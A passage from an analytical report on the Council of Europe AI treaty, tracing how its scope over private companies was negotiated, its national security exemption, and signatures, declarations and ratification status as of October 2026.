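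Admission still depends heavily on governments. Türkiye, for example, objected to the International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), and the committee at first went along. The Netherlands had the case reopened the next day. The members could not agree on whether to refer it to the Committee of Ministers and postponed that decision until June.

Observers attended the April meeting, where the committee discussed several HUDERIA documents, including guidance on consulting people affected by an AI system. The committee set up online working groups for some of the remaining work, on public procurement and on compatibility between HUDERIA and other frameworks. Neither the terms of reference nor the draft report has a rule on whether observers can join these groups. The same gap in the CAI's terms of reference had made the closed Drafting Group possible, but the stakes are lower here because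 HUDERIA is not binding.

The Conference of the Parties could matter more to NGOs, because it will oversee how governments carry out the treaty and may consider amendments. Hoxtell writes that it must allow non-state groups to be involved, but that governments have wide discretion over how. Governments will set its rules of procedure only after the treaty enters into force, which had not happened when CDNET met in April 2026. The first countries to ratify will therefore have the most say over whether NGOs can attend, speak and see documents. Hoxtell expects EU countries to be the largest group among them, and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026.

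## How far does the treaty reach private companies?

The treaty requires governments to address the risks of AI that companies develop or use on their own behalf, rather than for a public body, but lets governments choose how. The first drafts treated public and private AI much more alike. The United States and several allies wanted to leave companies outside the treaty unless a country opted to include them, while the EU wanted to cover companies unless a country opted to exempt them.

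### The drafts of the scope article

Two early readers of the zero draft disagreed about whether it covered companies. Statewatch reported in January 2023 that the draft's rules applied only to public sector AI systems. ICC had told its members after the September 2022 meeting that the draft also covered private sector activities.

ICC was right that the draft covered private companies. Article 4 of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft* (2022) applied the treaty to AI "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". A separate article set additional requirements for the public sector, such as a legal basis for each use of AI, which may have misled Statewatch. But the draft also required states to make the developers and users of high-risk systems, including companies, reduce the risks and keep records.

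Later drafts moved away from equal treatment:

| Draft | Whose AI the scope article covered | What states owed in respect of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, June 2022 | Public and private actors | Apply the treaty to them, apart from the extra public sector duties |
| Revised zero draft, January 2023 | Public and private actors | Apply the general principles, and make AI in essential services comply with existing human rights law |
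| Working draft, July 2023 | Not specified | No separate rule |
| Option A, December 2023 | Not specified | No separate rule |
| Option B, December 2023 | Public authorities and entities acting for them | Take "appropriate steps" to realise the treaty |
| Option C, December 2023 | Not specified | Take steps to address the risks "progressively" |
| Final text, May 2024 | Public authorities and private actors working for them, with a separate rule for other private actors | Address the risks, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations or by other measures |

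Some governments wanted a narrower treaty from the start. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft* (2022), Japan called the scope "unclear and too broad", and Switzerland wanted the treaty to reflect the different responsibilities of public and private actors. But the European Commission against Racism and Intolerance, a Council of Europe body, regretted that the stricter rules applied only to the public sector, because it considered discrimination by private bodies no less frequent or damaging.

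According to the Council of Europe's report, some unnamed delegations at the September 2022 meeting suggested focusing mainly on public authorities. The United States, at least, held that view from the start.

The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023) kept the reference to public and private actors but covered them in separate chapters. A government would have to ensure that public authorities' use of AI was fully compatible with its human rights obligations. For services such as health, housing and employment, it would only have to ensure that AI complied with the human rights requirements that national law already placed on companies, so the provision would have added little where the law required little of them.

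The CAI also took the HUDERIA risk assessment method out of the treaty in January 2023. The zero draft would have required states to adopt a method based on a model in its appendix, for both public and private AI. According to ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Slovakia warned that making the tool mandatory for private uses of AI would be problematic and could reduce uptake.

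The United States presented its opt-in clause at the Plenary that ended on 2 June 2023, Euractiv reported. The treaty would apply to AI that governments used or that others developed or used on their behalf. Each country could declare how much further to extend it.

A month later, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) dropped the reference to public and private actors. It covered AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, without specifying who ran them. In the legal analysis *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025) treats this as the point when the drafters removed direct regulation of private actors.

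That may read too much into the change, since a rule that does not mention companies may still cover them. In her report as the Parliamentary Assembly's rapporteur, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Ævarsdóttir (2024) interpreted nearly identical wording in Option A as covering companies, and supported it for that reason. The July wording was also only a proposal by the CAI's chair, which the committee had not yet discussed.

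The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (18 December 2023) set out the three options in the table. All three covered companies to some extent, whereas the US clause would have allowed leaving them out altogether. Options B and C gave states a weaker duty for companies than for public bodies.

The talks then reached a stalemate. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, reported that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK had threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. The European Commission offered an opt-out, but the Plenary did not decide, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*.

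Several opt-out clauses were still under consideration just before the final Plenary in March 2024. Ævarsdóttir writes that one of them would have let a country exempt companies only on strict conditions and would still have required it to take steps against the risks. The Drafting Group then agreed on the present Article 3 instead.

The final rule for companies most resembles Option C, but it drops the word "progressively", which would have let governments act gradually. It is also less specific, because it requires governments to act only in conformity with the Convention's "object and purpose", whereas Option C required them to act in accordance with "the requirements of this Convention".

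### Why governments disagreed

The limits of the president's powers shaped the US position. President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies, according to Hoxtell, and US negotiators did not want the treaty to go further than domestic policy. They could accept rules for companies working for public bodies because existing US law and policy already allowed such rules.

These limits explain why the United States wanted to keep its companies out of the treaty, but not why it rejected an opt-out that would have let it do so. The reason was partly political. An opt-out would have required the government to announce that it was exempting companies from a human rights treaty, an embarrassment that Hoxtell and Euractiv both point to.

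The motives of the US's allies are less clear. In 2022, Japan doubted that many of the zero draft's provisions were feasible, including the duty to assess risks in both the public and private sectors. Statewatch read the UK's early comments as an attempt to protect innovation and spare companies unnecessary burdens.

EU officials, like the NGOs, argued that a treaty limited to the public sector would be too narrow. The EU's own AI Act covered both public bodies and companies. But the Act also made it easier for the EU to compromise, because companies operating there would have to follow it whatever the treaty required. According to Hoxtell, the Commission and many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, cared more about attracting many countries than about an ambitious text.

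The Council of Europe's secretariat also wanted broad participation. A single anonymous source told Euractiv that the secretariat tolerated the opt-in proposal partly because it hoped the United States would pay to promote the treaty, as it did for the Budapest Convention.

The treaty requires every party to address the risks from private companies' AI and to declare how it will do so. Hoxtell credits the Commission with securing the declaration. Under the opt-in clause that the United States proposed in 2023, a country that made no declaration would have had no obligations regarding companies. Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in won, which is broadly true of the politics, since no country has to apply the treaty's detailed obligations to companies in general.

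### What Article 3 requires

The final text, which the Council of Europe (2024) published when ministers adopted it, has a different rule for each of two groups.

Article 3(1)(a) requires each party to apply the whole treaty to the AI activities of public authorities and of "private actors acting on their behalf". The explanatory report, as Stoyanova quotes it, counts regional and municipal bodies as public authorities. It also extends the rule to companies that work under a public contract or provide a public service.

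Article 3(1)(b) covers all other private actors. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from their AI activities, and must choose between two ways of doing so:

- It can apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI of the treaty to private actors. These chapters cover matters such as non-discrimination, transparency, remedies and risk assessment.
- It can take "other appropriate measures".

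A party must state its choice in a declaration when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time. Under either choice, it may not limit its existing international human rights obligations.

Imagine a tool that ranks job applications. What a government must do about it depends on who uses it:

1. A ministry uses the tool to recruit civil servants. The whole treaty applies. The government must have measures to prevent discrimination and to assess and reduce the tool's risks. If the tool could significantly affect applicants' rights, they must also be able to complain and to get enough information to contest a decision.
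2. A recruitment firm screens the same applicants under a contract with the ministry. The government has the same duties, because the firm is acting for a public authority. If the firm also uses the tool to hire its own office staff, Article 3(1)(b) applies to that use.
3. A supermarket chain uses the tool in a country that has chosen to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. The government must provide the supermarket's applicants with the same kinds of protection as the ministry's.
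4. The chain uses the tool in a country that has chosen "other appropriate measures". The government must still address the risk of discrimination, but it might rely on existing equality law, official guidance or a voluntary code. The treaty would not specifically require it to give applicants information or a way to complain.

In all four cases, the treaty's duties fall on the government. A rejected applicant would normally have to rely on the national laws and procedures the government had put in place.

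Companies also benefit from an exclusion for research and development on systems not yet available for use. The exclusion does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### An exemption or a looser duty?

Hoxtell says the treaty exempts most private sector activities, and in one passage says it excludes private sector applications. Stoyanova reads Article 3(1)(b) as binding states to regulate companies indirectly. She compares it to the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds states but can require them to protect people from private actors.

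The text supports Stoyanova. A party "shall address" the risks and cannot avoid this by a reservation, because the only reservation the treaty permits concerns the division of powers in federal states. Article 24 also requires each party to report within two years on what it has done under both parts of Article 3(1), which would make little sense if most companies were exempt.

The explanatory report supports the same reading, although it is not an authoritative interpretation. The passage that Stoyanova quotes describes the obligation as "binding" but adds that countries need not pass new laws and can use "administrative and voluntary measures". The draft that Ævarsdóttir quotes says that addressing risks means more than acknowledging them. The drafters also expected that countries which did not apply the full obligations to companies would develop their approach over time.

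Stoyanova goes further and finds it hard to distinguish clearly between the two choices. In practice, however, a government that applies Chapters II to VI takes on specific duties that others can check its conduct against, while one that takes other measures has a single general duty and much more room to argue that it has complied.

Hoxtell's reading therefore overstates the law, but it could prove close to the practice in some countries. A government could claim that it had addressed the risks through a voluntary code. The Conference of the Parties could criticise this but could only make recommendations, and the treaty leaves parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

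The choice of declaration probably matters most outside Europe. Council of Europe members already have some duties under the European Convention on Human Rights to protect people from abuses by private actors. The United States, Canada and Japan are not parties to it.

In her draft opinion for the Parliamentary Assembly, Ævarsdóttir called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole". She warned that the system of declarations would make the treaty's obligations less predictable, and urged all Council of Europe members to apply Chapters II to VI to companies. She could have accepted an opt-out with strict conditions, because companies would then have been covered by default. She did not propose an amendment on this point because she thought reopening the negotiations was unrealistic. She thought the reporting duty partly compensated for the loophole.

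### National security and defence

The zero draft already excluded national defence. The CAI's chair and secretariat explained in September 2022 that the Council of Europe's statute puts defence outside the organisation's mandate. The zero draft had no general exemption for national security, but it allowed governments to restrict certain procedural rights on security grounds, only where this was necessary and proportionate.

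According to Hoxtell, the EU needed a wider exemption for national security, and the United States argued against it. EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act because the EU's founding treaties leave it to member states. They then gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the Council of Europe's treaty. US officials feared that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could join the treaty and use the exemption to continue as before. The United States eventually accepted that the EU could not change its position.

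Hoxtell's account of the US position rests on two interviews, but an official document supports what Hoxtell says about the EU. In *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which approved ratification, the Council of the European Union tells the Commission not to discuss or take positions in the Conference of the Parties on national security uses of AI.

Under the final Article 3(2), a party need not apply the treaty to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, "with the understanding that" they comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. An option from December 2023 would have exempted only activities related to "essential" security interests, and only "if" they met those standards. The final exemption is not limited to public bodies, so it could cover a company that supplies AI to an intelligence service. Ordinary police work remains under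 the treaty unless national security is at stake, according to the draft explanatory report.

Ævarsdóttir found this exemption harder to accept than the compromise on companies. She proposed letting governments restrict the treaty only where necessary for national security or defence, and deleting the separate exclusion for defence. The ministers adopted neither change.

### Declarations, signatures and ratifications

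On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe members outside the EU, five other countries (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the EU. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026.

Three signatories had made the declaration that Article 3 requires:

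- Norway declared on signing in September 2024 that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors.
- Ukraine declared on signing in May 2025 that it would take "other appropriate measures". It did not specify them.
- The EU declared on ratifying that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU. It will do so by implementing the AI Act, and other EU law may contribute.

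The EU's declaration probably adds little to what companies in the EU must already do. Under the Council of the EU's decision, the EU will implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. If Ukraine ratifies the treaty, its first report under Article 24 may be more informative, because Ukraine would have to explain what its other measures are.

The United States, the UK, Canada, Japan and Israel can wait until they ratify to make their declarations. Hoxtell thinks US ratification is highly unlikely under the Trump administration.

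The treaty was not yet in force in October 2026. Some websites wrongly say that it took effect in 2025, when nobody had ratified it. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member.

The three are also unlikely to be EU countries. The Council of the EU decided that only the EU itself should become a party, and the EU will seek 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each EU country. If it does not get them, the Commission should propose that EU countries be allowed to join as well. But the Conference will set its voting rules only after the treaty enters into force, so the first three member states will probably have to come from the 15 that have signed.

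The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October 2026, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.
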